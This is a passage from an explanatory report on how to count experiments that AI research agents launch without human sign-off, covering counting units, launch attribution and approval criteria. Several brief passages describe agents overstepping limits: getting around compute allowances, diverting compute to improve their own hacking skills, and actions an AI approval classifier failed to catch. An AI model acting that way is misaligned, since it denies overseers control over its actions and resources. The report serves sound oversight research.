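# Counting experiments launched by AI research agents without human sign-off

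## What the count measures and why it is wanted

Companies that develop AI systems improve them largely by experiment. Someone has an idea, tests it on a model and uses the result to choose what to try next. People used to do all of this themselves, but since about 2025 they have been handing parts of it to research agents. A research agent is an AI system that carries out research tasks over many steps, including writing code and starting jobs on a computing cluster, the shared pool of processors on which a company trains its models. The unapproved share is the proportion of agent-started experiments that don't have a human's permission, and it is a candidate measure of how far a company has automated its research.

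### From an idea to a result

Suppose a team wants to know whether a language model does better at arithmetic when its training data contains more worked examples. To test this, someone writes a configuration, a file that specifies everything about one training job, including the model, the data, the training time and the number of processors. The file then goes to the cluster's scheduler, a program that queues jobs and assigns processors to them. The launch is the act that commits computing resources to the job, and it is often a single typed command. Some hours later, the job has produced a trained model and a training log. The team tests the model and uses the scores to decide whether to continue.

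A run is one execution of one configuration. A single run would not settle the arithmetic question, because nobody knows in advance how many worked examples to add and because scores can vary by chance. So the team tries four proportions, three times each. These twelve runs form a sweep, a set of runs that vary chosen settings of the same experiment. The team then gives each of the twelve models an arithmetic test. Each test is an evaluation, a run that tests an existing model and does not train one. If one proportion looks good, the team trains a larger model with it and evaluates that model too. All the runs that serve the one research question make up a campaign. Their computing is usually measured in GPU-hours, and one GPU-hour is one graphics processor used for one hour.

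| Part of the campaign | Runs | Processors per run | Hours per run | GPU-hours in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep on the small model | 12 | 8 | 5 | 480 |
| Evaluations of the small models | 12 | 1 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Training of the larger model | 1 | 64 | 20 | 1,280 |
| Evaluation of the larger model | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Whole campaign | 26 | | | 1,768 |

One run out of 26 takes nearly three quarters of the computing.

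### What the agent does, and where a human could step in

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this loop into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, is more detailed and lists more than sixty tasks in six categories. One category, "Run", includes watching jobs in progress and rescuing the ones that fail.

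Agents now take part in every step of an experiment. They write the code and the configuration, submit the job, restart it if it crashes and plot the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses its own model, Claude, describes a small-scale version of this process. In the test, Claude has to speed up code that trains a small model, so it repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. Asking a person's permission before each timing would defeat the purpose. In May 2025, Claude's best average speed-up was roughly threefold; by April 2026, a newer version reached about 52-fold.

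People have kept the most control over choosing what to try, though they have less than before. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, a group of Claude agents worked on an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Humans picked the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents designed every experiment, and in 800 cumulative hours they closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of it in a week. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

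A company could require a human's permission when the agent proposes a line of work, when it has written the configuration, at launch, or before it scales up a promising result. Sign-off, or approval, here means a recorded decision to permit the work, made before launch by a human with authority to refuse. A researcher who reads the results the next morning and accepts them has reviewed the experiment but has not signed it off. Review and sign-off are easy to confuse. Epoch AI rates the automation of each task from 0 to 5, and at level 4, where the AI "leads", the human supervises, corrects the course and "approves outputs". An agent at that level might still launch every run without prior approval. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people still choose the research aims, select which findings to follow up, and decide on scaling, pausing and deployment, but an ordinary small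 run can start without any of those decisions.

### The fraction

In words, the measure is:

unapproved share = experiments counted as lacking sign-off ÷ all experiments counted

Both the total number of experiments and the number launched without sign-off need to be defined before anyone can count them. Suppose an agent working on arithmetic trains 12 models in a sweep, then trains one larger model, and evaluates each model once. A researcher approves only the larger model's training. If every run counts as an experiment, 25 of 26 experiments (96%) lacked sign-off. If an evaluation counts as part of the experiment that produced the model, 12 of 13 lacked it. If the sweep also counts as a single experiment, one of two lacked it.

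The numerator is no better defined than the denominator. The researcher may have told the agent at the outset to find out whether worked examples help. If that instruction counts as approval for every run the agent needed, the unapproved share is zero.

The share also depends on which experiments are included in the denominator. Researchers still start jobs by hand, and a person who launches their own run has agreed to it. A company that includes those runs will report a lower share than one that leaves them out, even if both have the same agents working under the same rules. If human launches are included, the share will also rise as agents take over more of the launching, even if what they may do without sign-off stays the same.

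### Oversight needed and oversight achieved

Chan and colleagues give the best account of why this count matters. They define oversight of AI research as the extent to which a person or organisation understands the process and exercises informed control over it. They separate three quantities. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs. Oversight achieved is how much people actually carry out. Oversight capacity is their ability to carry it out, which includes expertise, working hours and monitoring tools. The oversight gap is oversight demand minus oversight achieved. Capacity is not part of the calculation because a company can have enough staff to check every configuration and still not check them, whether to save money or through negligence.

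Agents affect all of these quantities, and not always in the same direction. They run more experiments per day than people do, which creates more decisions to review. Errors may become more frequent, or less frequent if the agents are more careful than the people they replace. Agents leave detailed logs, and researchers could use the time they save on routine work for checking. But Chan and colleagues also warn that researchers could lose their first-hand knowledge of systems they no longer handle, and that companies might employ fewer researchers.

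The unapproved share measures only part of the oversight achieved. Sign-off gives a person control over an experiment, but the share doesn't show whether that person understood it. It also doesn't measure how much oversight the experiments needed. Ten thousand half-hour evaluations without sign-off may be harmless, while one large training run without it may not be. A rise in the share therefore has at least two possible explanations. The company may have let its checking slip, or it may have stopped requiring sign-off for trivial runs so that its researchers can look properly at the expensive ones. Telling these apart requires knowing the size and purpose of the runs, and Chan and colleagues say their own metrics work best in combination.

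There are reasons to expect the share to rise in any case. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, point out that a research process moves only as fast as its slowest stage, and that humans become the slowest stage once agents do most of the work. They cite Anthropic's report that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. Not all of that time is spent waiting for permission, but removing permission requirements is an obvious way to reduce it.

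They worry that an agent with bad aims could use this freedom to put computing into research the company does not want, such as improving its own hacking skills, or to approve safety experiments that waste resources. Chan and colleagues have in mind more everyday uses for data on automation. A company has to judge whether human review is keeping pace with what its agents produce, and a government may have to decide whether to require a minimum of human involvement. Such a requirement would be hard to write, and harder to enforce, without some count of this sort.

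### Who has proposed it

Nobody seems to have proposed exactly this fraction, though several proposals come near it.

The most similarly worded proposal comes from Pistillo and colleagues, most of them at the safety organisation Apollo Research. They want governments to set a standard for what AI companies disclose about the work they hand to agents. One of their suggested measures is the set of permissions that let agents "run experiments without human approval", and as a practical stand-in they suggest the amount of computing that agents can allocate to experiments at their own discretion. This stand-in measures what agents are allowed to use, whereas the unapproved share is based on the experiments they actually launch. Agents with a large allowance might use little of it. Agents with no allowance might get around the rule and launch experiments anyway, and an accurate count would include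 those launches even though the allowance was zero.

The same authors distinguish direction-setting, which is deciding what questions to investigate and which experiments to run, from authorization, which is approving decisions that would have severe or hard-to-reverse effects if wrong. The unapproved share measures neither, since an agent can think up an experiment that a human then approves, or launch a human's idea without approval. The share also includes thousands of small runs that nobody would call consequential.

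None of the 14 metrics Chan and colleagues propose is the share of experiments launched without human approval, although they do propose lists of what agents may do without approval and a survey of AI's part in high-stakes decisions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) covers three of the company's own measurements: how much of the research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents' actions, and where its computing power goes. OpenAI tracks the number of experiments per researcher, which is closer to the denominator of the unapproved share. Fortune (2026) reported that this number was at a record high in mid-August. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) lists the same kind of figure as "experiment velocity". This figure can double without any change in how many experiments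 a human approved.

The measure closest in form to the unapproved share concerns pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code that a reviewer normally has to accept before they take effect. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks*, would like to know what fraction of pull requests inside AI companies were both mostly written and mostly reviewed by AI. She prefers this to the percentage of code that AI writes, which company leaders like to cite. Both her fraction and the unapproved share measure how much work passed a checkpoint with little or no human involvement.

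### Two figures that measure something else

The percentage of code that AI writes is the figure most likely to stand in for the unapproved share in public discussion, because companies publish it. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, and Pistillo and colleagues cite a figure above 90% for November. These figures measure who wrote the code, so they can be much higher or lower than the unapproved share. If agents write all the code at a company but a researcher reads and starts every job, the code figure is 100% and the unapproved share is zero. An agent that takes training code humans wrote years ago, changes a number in the configuration and launches forty runs without approval adds forty experiments to the unapproved count but almost no AI-written code.

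The code figure is also hard to define. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* raises the question of whether to include scripts and commands that someone uses once and throws away. This matters for counting experiments because the command that launches a run is typically one of these, so a tally of merged code will usually leave it out.

The other figure is how long an agent works alone, which people use in two senses. The evaluation organisation METR publishes a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete, and Epoch AI explains that this length is the time a skilled human would take. When Anthropic credits Claude Opus 4.6 with 12-hour tasks, it means tasks that would take a person 12 hours, though the model may finish much sooner. The time horizon measures ability on test tasks, and a company could have very able agents and still require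 human sign-off for every job they start.

In the other sense, the figure is the clock time between one human intervention and the next. This describes real use, but it does not track launches either. An agent can spend a whole night reading old logs and launch nothing, or start a sweep of twelve runs in its first minute and stop. An interruption is also not the same as a sign-off. An agent that pauses every ten minutes to ask which chart the researcher prefers never works alone for long, but it may have launched every run without sign-off.

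## What counts as one experiment, and when the agent launched it

To calculate the share of experiments launched without human approval, a company needs a rule for where one experiment ends and the next begins, and another for which experiments its agents started. Researchers rarely needed either rule when they did the work themselves. In conversation, "an experiment" can mean a five-minute test or three months of work, and the person who had the idea usually also ran the command.

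### Five possible units

The smallest candidate is the submitted job, which is one request to the cluster's scheduler. Schedulers record jobs automatically, so this count doesn't rely on anyone keeping notes, but it does depend on how the work is divided into jobs. Slurm, a scheduler that many research clusters use, lets a user submit a large set of similar jobs with one command, as a "job array". According to *Job Array Support*, a manual page from Slurm's developer, SchedMD, Slurm first creates a single record for the whole array and adds more as individual tasks start. If an agent submits the twelve small models from the arithmetic example as an array, the queue holds one record at first and twelve once they are all training. An array can hold 1,001 tasks by default and about four million at most. A single job can also contain several experiments. If its script trains twenty models in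 a row, the scheduler still records one job.

Counting runs avoids this, because each execution counts once, however it reached the cluster. Experiment trackers, the programs in which researchers log settings and results, use nearly the same unit. In MLflow, an open-source tracker, a run is one execution of a piece of code, such as a training script. Weights & Biases, which sells a rival tracker, defines a run as "a single unit of computation", and a new one begins whenever the code calls a start function. In one of its examples, a script simulates ten passes over the training data but calls that function once, so the tracker logs one run. If the script called it on every pass, the same work would appear as ten runs. According to Weights & Biases' *wandb.Run*, teams that train one model on many processors together can log everything as one run or log one run per process. The larger model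 in the arithmetic campaign used 64 processors, so it could show up as 64 runs. A company should therefore count distinct configurations rather than copy the tracker's total.

Even an accurate run count is easy to inflate. An agent can more than triple its total by repeating every setting ten times instead of three, and a half-hour evaluation counts as much as a training run that takes most of a day.

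A sweep is closer to what many researchers would call one experiment, since its runs are only informative when compared with each other. But where one sweep ends and another begins depends on how a team labels its runs. Hugging Face's *Hyperparameter Sweeps*, part of the manual for the tracker Trackio, explains that the tool deliberately has no special feature for sweeps, so a sweep is an ordinary loop of runs with the same group label. A team could put a month of work under one label and report one sweep, or label each setting separately and report dozens. Kempner Institute's *Weights & Biases*, a page of the handbook for an AI research centre at Harvard, instead calls each run inside a sweep "one experiment".

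Counting by campaign is less sensitive to how agents organise their code. But campaigns are defined by research questions, and narrow questions are often part of broader ones. Whether worked examples help with arithmetic is part of the question of how to improve a model's mathematics, which is part of the question of how to build a better model. A company that words its questions broadly enough will have only a handful of campaigns a year. Some runs also serve two questions, as when two teams compare their results with the same baseline model.

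The largest unit comes from *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, in which Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield propose that auditors test whether researchers understand the work their agents have done. They would audit "contributions", which are meaningful pieces of research work that change the organisation's products or beliefs and for which a person or team is accountable. A contribution can be a completed experiment and its conclusions, a new dataset, or a change to the training recipe. Contributions are defined by their purpose and effect rather than their size, so a single one may involve hundreds of agent runs.

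Counting contributions makes sense for an audit. A team can't be expected to remember why an agent tried a particular setting in March, but it should be able to explain why it changed its training data. Contributions are a poor unit for measuring the share of work launched without approval, because nobody knows at launch whether a run will change anyone's beliefs. A company could only count contributions afterwards, and it might never count abandoned work, even though that work used computing without permission. The definition also guarantees an accountable human, because Bodkin and colleagues assign responsibility to whoever directed the work and accepted its results, but that person may not have approved any run in advance.

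The software adds to the confusion, because the same words refer to different units in different tools.

| Tool or guide | Word | What it covers | Nearest unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slurm | Job | One submission, or one task of an array after it starts | Submitted job |
| MLflow | Run | One execution of a piece of code | Run |
| MLflow | Experiment | The runs and models for one task | Campaign |
| Weights & Biases | Run | Everything the code logs after one call of the start function | Run |
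| Kempner Institute | Experiment | One run within a sweep | Run |

Readers can't compare two companies' counts of "experiments", such as the experiments per researcher that OpenAI tracks, until each company says what it counts as one experiment. The run is the best unit to count, because a list of runs labelled by sweep and campaign can also be used to count sweeps and campaigns, while the number of runs can't be worked out from a count of campaigns alone.

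### Restarts, branches and small tests

The definition of a run, "one execution of one configuration", sounds exact, but clusters interrupt, restart and branch their work all the time.

If a machine fails in the middle of a job, Slurm puts the job back in the queue unless the user has told it not to, according to *Scenario 2* in AWS's documentation. A SchedMD support ticket, *Job exit with NODE_FAIL and resumed on another node with same ID* (2019), describes a job whose machine failed after five days. Two minutes later, Slurm started the job again on a different machine under the same number, and the accounting table then had two rows for it. The cluster's administrators later found that their own settings had caused this. Nobody had decided to run the job twice, and the configuration was the same, so this should count as one run and one launch, even though counting rows would give two.

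When an agent repairs code after a crash and runs it again, each attempt counts as a new run. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), a paper on agents that build medical AI models for clinicians, reproduces the instructions its agent follows. If a run yields no score, the agent reads the last 50 lines of the log, tries to fix the code, and gives up if a few attempts fail. A researcher could fairly describe a success after several repairs as one experiment, but each repair attempt ran altered code, used the cluster, and followed a new decision by the agent. A company can mark failed attempts so that readers can leave them out.

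Long training runs also stop on purpose. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a partly trained model, from which training can continue later. University of Utah's *Automatic Job Requeuing (Checkpointing)* describes how to use checkpoints on a cluster that limits jobs to a few hours. A minute before time runs out, Slurm sends a signal, the program saves a checkpoint, and the job goes back in the queue under the same job number. With a four-hour limit, a twenty-hour training run would pass through the queue five or six times and still be one run. The tracker will count it as one run only if the restarted program supplies the old run's identifier. Training code from the Kempner Institute restores that identifier automatically. Under the rules in Weights & Biases' *Resume a run*, a program that restarts with a different identifier can begin a new run, so that one training job looks like several.

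An agent might train a model halfway, return to a checkpoint and continue with a lower learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. The configuration is then different. Weights & Biases' *Fork a run* treats this branch as a new run and leaves the original intact. Trainy's *Run Forking* describes a smaller tracker that does the same, but the branch keeps its parent's experiment name, so a count of distinct names would miss it. Kempner Institute's *Reproducing W&B Runs* describes rewinding, which instead alters the history of the original run, so an agent that rewinds and then changes a setting may leave one record even though it trained with two configurations.

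The same rule applies when a subagent (an agent started by another agent) makes the branch, so the subagent has launched one new run. The computing before the branch belongs to the original run. In Trainy's tracker, a forked run inherits its parent's earlier results, so anyone who adds up training steps across both runs will count the shared steps twice.

A smoke test is a run of a minute or so that checks whether the code starts at all. Few researchers would call it an experiment, because its result has no bearing on the research question. A company could exclude every run under ten minutes, but some agents do all their research in five-minute runs. It could exclude runs by purpose instead, but then it has to trust the agent's descriptions, and the company itself has a reason to describe many short, unapproved runs as smoke tests. It is safer to count smoke tests and report them on a separate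 line with their GPU-hours. A real training run mislabeled as a smoke test would then stand out because it used more compute.

The number of runs can also depend on how a script handles evaluations. In an example from MLflow, a script makes 100 passes over the data, saves a checkpoint every ten passes and scores each checkpoint inside the same run, so it performs ten tests without adding any runs. If an engineer rewrites the script to submit each test as a separate job, the same tests on the same models add ten runs to the total. Nobody makes a new decision at each checkpoint in either version, so it is reasonable to count automatic evaluations as part of the training run that triggers them. An evaluation that someone requests separately should count as its own run.

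Trackers can also combine separate evaluations into one run. The add-on inspect-wandb sends results from Inspect, a framework for testing models, to the tracker Weights & Biases. According to inspect-wandb's *Concepts*, a whole set of evaluations becomes one run there, while each model's attempt at one task is an "evaluation". Five models on twenty tasks would be one run and 100 evaluations. If someone starts the same set again the next day with the same log folder, the new results go into the old run.

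The hardest case is a sweep in which each setting depends on the last result. The sweep software from Weights & Biases can choose settings by grid search, which tries every combination, random search, which draws them by chance, or Bayesian search, which uses the results so far to estimate which settings look promising. Random search continues until someone stops it, so the number of runs may be unknown when the sweep begins. A Bayesian sweep is still a sweep, because whoever set it up decided in advance which settings could vary, how far, and by what rule the program would choose their values. An AI agent that looks at the last score and decides to replace the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model during training) isn't restricted in this way.

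In Weights & Biases, a "sweep agent" is a small non-AI program that fetches the next settings from a server and starts a run with them. A company that searched its tracker for runs started by "agents" could therefore count thousands that people had set up entirely by themselves.

### One night of autoresearch

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *autoresearch* (2026), a small working example of an agent that runs experiments overnight. The repository has three main files. The first prepares the data and does the scoring, and it stays fixed. The second holds the model and the training code, which the agent may change freely. The third is a page of instructions written by the human. The agent edits the training code, trains for five minutes on a single graphics processor, checks the score, keeps or discards the change, and starts again. The score is the average number of bits the model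 needs to encode each byte of text it hasn't seen, so lower is better.

Karpathy expects about 12 experiments an hour and about 100 in a night. The five minutes allotted to each run don't include start-up time, so the actual counts are probably a little lower. A hundred such runs use roughly eight GPU-hours, about a fifth of what a single small model used in the arithmetic sweep.

His repository uses the word "experiment" both ways. Each five-minute training run is an experiment, but in the suggested opening message to the agent, "kick off a new experiment" means starting the whole session. Other units give different counts for the same night. If the agent works on a processor that someone reserved for the night, the scheduler may record only one job. The night isn't a sweep, because the agent can change the architecture, the optimiser or anything else in the file. It is one campaign, because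 every run has the same goal of getting the lowest score in five minutes. It may be one contribution if the researcher adopts the improved code, and none if she looks at the results in the morning and deletes them.

For the unapproved share, a night of autoresearch counts as about a hundred experiments in one campaign. Each run tests a different change, which the agent chooses beforehand. The measure is supposed to capture those choices, and counting the night as one experiment would hide nearly all of them. A good objection is that a hundred tiny runs on one processor can make a hobby project look as heavily automated as a large laboratory. That is a reason to publish the number of campaigns and GPU-hours next to the run count, while still counting each run separately.

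Including failures in the count also matters. In the loop, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the agent commits a code change if the score improves and otherwise rolls it back. If most ideas failed, counting only the committed changes would miss most of that night's experiments.

Later projects have adapted the design, and in some of them it is harder to tell whether a person or the agent decided to continue. The instructions in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* set a maximum number of loops and forbid the agent to pause and ask the human whether to continue. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), where an agent searches for prediction models that are easier to interpret, the loop typically lasts 50 to 200 iterations. If the agent stops early, it automatically receives the message "Continue." In the transcript, this could look like an instruction from a person, and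 an auditor who read it that way would wrongly count the launches that followed as human-approved.

### Who launched the run

Before an experiment runs, someone has to choose it, write its configuration, and submit it. A researcher working alone does all three, so it doesn't matter which step defines the launch. When an agent takes part, it may do some steps while a human does others, so who launched the experiment can depend on which step counts.

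Submission is the easiest event to observe but the least informative about whether an agent launched an experiment. *Athanor* (2026), for example, presents a system for research on post-training, the further training a model receives after it has learned from a large body of text. A team of agents reads the shared record of earlier results and requests new jobs and evaluations with a short command. The command returns immediately, and a separate service launches the requests that are ready. If we counted whatever submits a job as its launcher, the agents in this system would never launch anything.

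A better rule is to count a run as an agent launch if an agent made the last decision to send that particular configuration to the cluster. Anything that merely passed the order on does not count as a decision.

| Case | Chose the experiment | Configured it | Submitted it | Whose launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher dictates the exact command | Human | Human | Agent | Human |
| A researcher names the experiment and the agent fills in the settings | Human | Agent | Agent | Agent |
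| The agent writes the configuration, and a researcher reads it and types the command | Agent | Agent | Human | Human |
| The agent requests a job through a service | Agent | Agent | Service | Agent |
| An agent writes a script and schedules it | Agent | Agent | Script | Agent |
| A subagent starts a run for the agent above it | First agent | Subagent | Subagent | Agent |

When a person dictates the exact command, the run counts as a human launch because the agent has nothing left to decide. If that job runs out of memory and the agent halves the batch size (the number of examples the model processes at once) and resubmits it, the second run counts as the agent's launch because the agent departed from the dictated command. The two jobs may look alike in the cluster's log, with the same account and nearly the same command, so the company would also need the conversation to tell them apart.

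When a script runs on a schedule, the decision to run an experiment can come long before the launch. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* includes an example of a program that runs every night. It looks for software issues that an agent could fix, starts one subagent for each, allows it up to 20 steps, and passes successful fixes to another agent for review. A script that retrained a model on each day's new data could work the same way, with no one deciding each night that the training should happen. If an agent wrote the script and set the timetable, every run is an agent launch, even months after that agent finished its work. If a researcher read the script and set the timetable herself, the launches are hers. But if an agent chooses which settings to try each night, the launches are the agent's, no matter who set the timetable.

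When agents start other agents, the last decision determines who launched an experiment, because tracing the chain back to the first instruction would always lead to a person. Every launch would then count as human, and the measure would be useless. This problem is becoming less hypothetical. Bodkin and colleagues quote Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, describing a stage of AI adoption in which Claude starts most of the agents and hundreds or thousands run at once. Cherny puts Anthropic one step below that stage and "pushing toward" it.

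An agent launches an experiment only when it commits computing to a training run or an evaluation. Starting the agent does not count, and neither does the agent's own reasoning, even though it often uses many processors. If an agent and its subagent both log the same experiment, it counts once.

### How people and agents divide the decisions

There is some evidence on who chooses the work and who carries it out, but it comes from coding in general, not AI research. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and sorted them into planning decisions (such as what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) and execution decisions (such as which files to change, what code to write and which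 commands to run). It then attributed each decision to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

Under these definitions, choosing an experiment is mostly planning, while configuring and submitting it are mostly execution. The same session can therefore look closely directed or largely automated, depending on whether "launching" means choosing the experiment or configuring and submitting it. The study also found that each message from a person led to about ten actions by Claude on average. The average was about eight when people made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about sixteen when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

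Anthropic's data don't show that agents launch 80% of experiments. Most of the sessions involved writing, fixing or testing ordinary software, and many of the users were managers, analysts or designers. Each session contributes one pair of percentages, so a session that starts a hundred runs counts the same in the average as one that corrects a typo. Anthropic also left out non-interactive use, which most likely includes the overnight loops and which it describes as a substantial share of activity. If those loops resemble autoresearch, in which the person writes one page of instructions and the agent chooses every change, people's share of the planning would be lower there. The classifications are also uncertain, since the classifiers agreed with a stronger reference model on most but not all sessions.

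For AI research itself, Pistillo and colleagues conclude from public evidence that the leading companies are close to handing over execution entirely. They cite OpenAI's research organisation, which in November 2026 was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Agent workdays, like the time an agent works alone, can't be converted into launches. But if agents do nearly all the execution, they presumably submit most of the jobs, and counting by who submitted the job would soon attribute close to 100% of experiments to agents everywhere. Companies would then differ only in who chooses the experiments.

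### All experiments, or only the agents'

With the unit and the launch settled, the denominator can include every run or only those that agents launched. Let A be the number of agent launches, H the number of human launches, and U the number of agent launches without sign-off. Runs that people launch themselves never enter U, even if no manager approved them, because the measure concerns what agents do. The two versions of the share are then related in a simple way:

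U ÷ (A + H) = (U ÷ A) × (A ÷ (A + H))

The share of all experiments that agents launch without sign-off equals the share of agent launches that lack sign-off, multiplied by the agents' share of all launches. Suppose agents launch 400 of a company's 1,000 experiments in a month, and 300 of those 400 lack sign-off. That is 75% of agent launches and 30% of all experiments. A year later, under the same rules, agents launch 800 of 1,000 experiments, and 600 of those 800 lack sign-off. The share of agent launches is still 75%, but the share of all experiments has doubled to 60%.

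The share of all experiments launched without human permission measures how much of a company's research goes ahead without it, and the rise to 60% is a real change in that amount. To judge how closely people control the agents, readers should use the share of agent launches only, which stayed at 75%. They could calculate both shares if a company published A, H and U.

The agents-only version is more sensitive to the definition of a launch. Suppose agents submit all 1,000 of a company's runs, including 500 that researchers dictated word for word. Of the other 500, 400 had no sign-off. The share without sign-off is 40% (400 of 1,000) if every run an agent submits counts as an agent launch, but 80% (400 of 500) if the dictated runs count as human launches. Under the first definition, the company could lower its share further by having researchers dictate extra trivial jobs, without checking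 any more of the runs its agents choose.

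## What counts as human approval

Two companies could agree on which experiments their agents launched and still disagree about how many lacked sign-off, because they accept different things as approval. One might accept a researcher's nod in a meeting, or her watching the job without stopping it, while the other accepts only a click on a request that named the run. The earlier definition of sign-off settles most of these cases, but a company also has to require that the person approving knew what the agent was about to run.

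### What each condition excludes

Approval counts only if a human makes the decision, because the share is supposed to measure how much research goes ahead without a person's decision. Permission from a second AI system, which Claude Code now uses by default for many customers, doesn't count. If an AI reviewer catches more dangerous actions than people do, requiring human approval could make research slower and less safe. That may be a good reason to use AI reviewers, but experiments approved only by them would still count as launched without human sign-off.

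The decision also has to come before the launch. Suppose an agent starts the twenty-hour training run from the arithmetic campaign, and a researcher notices five minutes later and lets it continue. The run lacked sign-off because she had no part in committing the processors. She could have stopped it after about 5 of its 1,280 GPU-hours, which is nearly as good as refusing it, but a five-minute run would have finished before she looked. Letting a job continue also usually leaves no trace, so nobody could tell later whether she had made a decision or just hadn't noticed.

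Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer needs the power to change what happens, which excludes mere observers and people with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. An approval page would fail this condition if clicking "no" only logged a comment and the job started anyway. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those with one.

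This condition is hard to check because outsiders can't easily see pressure. A junior researcher may be formally free to refuse a run but know that refusing will annoy the colleague whose job she holds up. A company can't measure such pressure for every run, but it can test whether a refusal keeps the job off the cluster, and the count should require at least that much. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, would go further and separate the overseer from anyone who benefits from the approved work. That is a sensible safeguard for expensive runs, but requiring it for sign-off would disqualify every researcher who approves her own agent's experiments, even if she reads each one carefully and often says no.

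The approver also has to know what the agent is going to run, and approval requests often show a command but not what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but permits whatever code the script contains. Uninformative requests were a factor in 31 of the 290 reports it covers. Experiments are especially prone to this problem because an agent working in the style of autoresearch rewrites the training file and can then start it with the same command every time, so the approver can't tell from the command which experiment will run.

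If approvers had to know everything, however, almost no approval would count. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, 69% of whom agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents write. A workable rule is to judge an approval by what the request contained rather than by what the approver understood. The request should specify the run's configuration, exact code version, purpose and expected GPU-hours. By this rule, a researcher who tells an agent to find out whether worked examples help has at most given a wider permission. She has not signed off the individual runs, because no configuration existed when she wrote the instruction.

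Finally, the decision has to be recorded. A spoken "go ahead" counts as missing even if it meets all the other conditions, because a later reader can't tell whether the conversation took place. The measured share of experiments launched without approval will therefore be too high at companies that keep poor records. Such companies may be common, since only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues reported logging or auditing what their agents did.

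The record must also show that a person gave the answer. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes how to build a harness, the program that carries out a model's requests and decides which of them need permission. Joshi's design marks messages that a person types. Such a mark would distinguish a person's answer from an automatic one, like the "Continue." in *Agentic-imodels*.

### Monitoring, review and silence

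People also oversee agents in ways that fail one of these conditions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an interview study that found developers oversee agents in four ways: setting limits in advance, planning together with the agent, monitoring it in real time and reviewing its work afterwards. Setting limits and planning can include sign-off if they produce a recorded decision about the runs, but monitoring and review cannot.

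| What happens | Why it isn't sign-off | How to class the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher watches the run and could stop it | The run has already started | No sign-off, monitored |
| A researcher reads the results and accepts them | The run is over | No sign-off, reviewed |
| The agent announces a run and nobody objects by a deadline | Nobody made a decision | No sign-off, unanswered |
| Another AI system permits the run | No human made the decision | No sign-off, AI-approved |

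Monitoring can replace approval as people get used to their agents. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, Anthropic found that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. If researchers behave the same way, the share of a company's experiments launched without approval could rise even as its staff intervene more. That is a reason to publish how often people stop runs. However, a run launched without sign-off still counts as one if someone later stops it.

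A launch that goes ahead because nobody objected by a deadline has no sign-off of its own. This case is harder to classify because the deadline gives people a chance to refuse, and many committees work this way. But the record is the same whether a researcher read the announcement and had no objection or was asleep, and agents do much of their work at night. If someone with authority adopted the deadline rule for a described class of runs, that earlier decision may count as a wider permission, and the company should cite it instead of the silence.

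### Permission from another AI system

In auto mode, Claude Code sends many of its actions to a classifier, a second model that decides whether to allow them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier as "acting as a substitute for a human approver". Most shell commands and the creation of subagents go through this check, but file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder skip it. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to justify a bad action. A quick first stage allows or flags each action, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged ones.

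Anthropic tested the full system on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4%. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded the user's authorisation. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. An AI approver for experiments would face the same difficulty in judging whether a broad research instruction covered an expensive training run.

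The classifier was also built to catch risky actions, not to judge whether an experiment is worth running, as a research manager would. Its default rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting outside sources and interfering with shared systems. In one incident inside Anthropic, it flagged commands that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. A training run that is merely pointless would probably pass, since it breaks none of these rules.

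A single session can include launches permitted by the user and launches permitted by auto mode, because Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. A company therefore has to record who or what permitted each launch, not just the mode in which the session began. The use of auto mode also doesn't show that a researcher chose to delegate approval, because new sessions on several plans have started in that mode by default since August 2026, as they do inside Anthropic.

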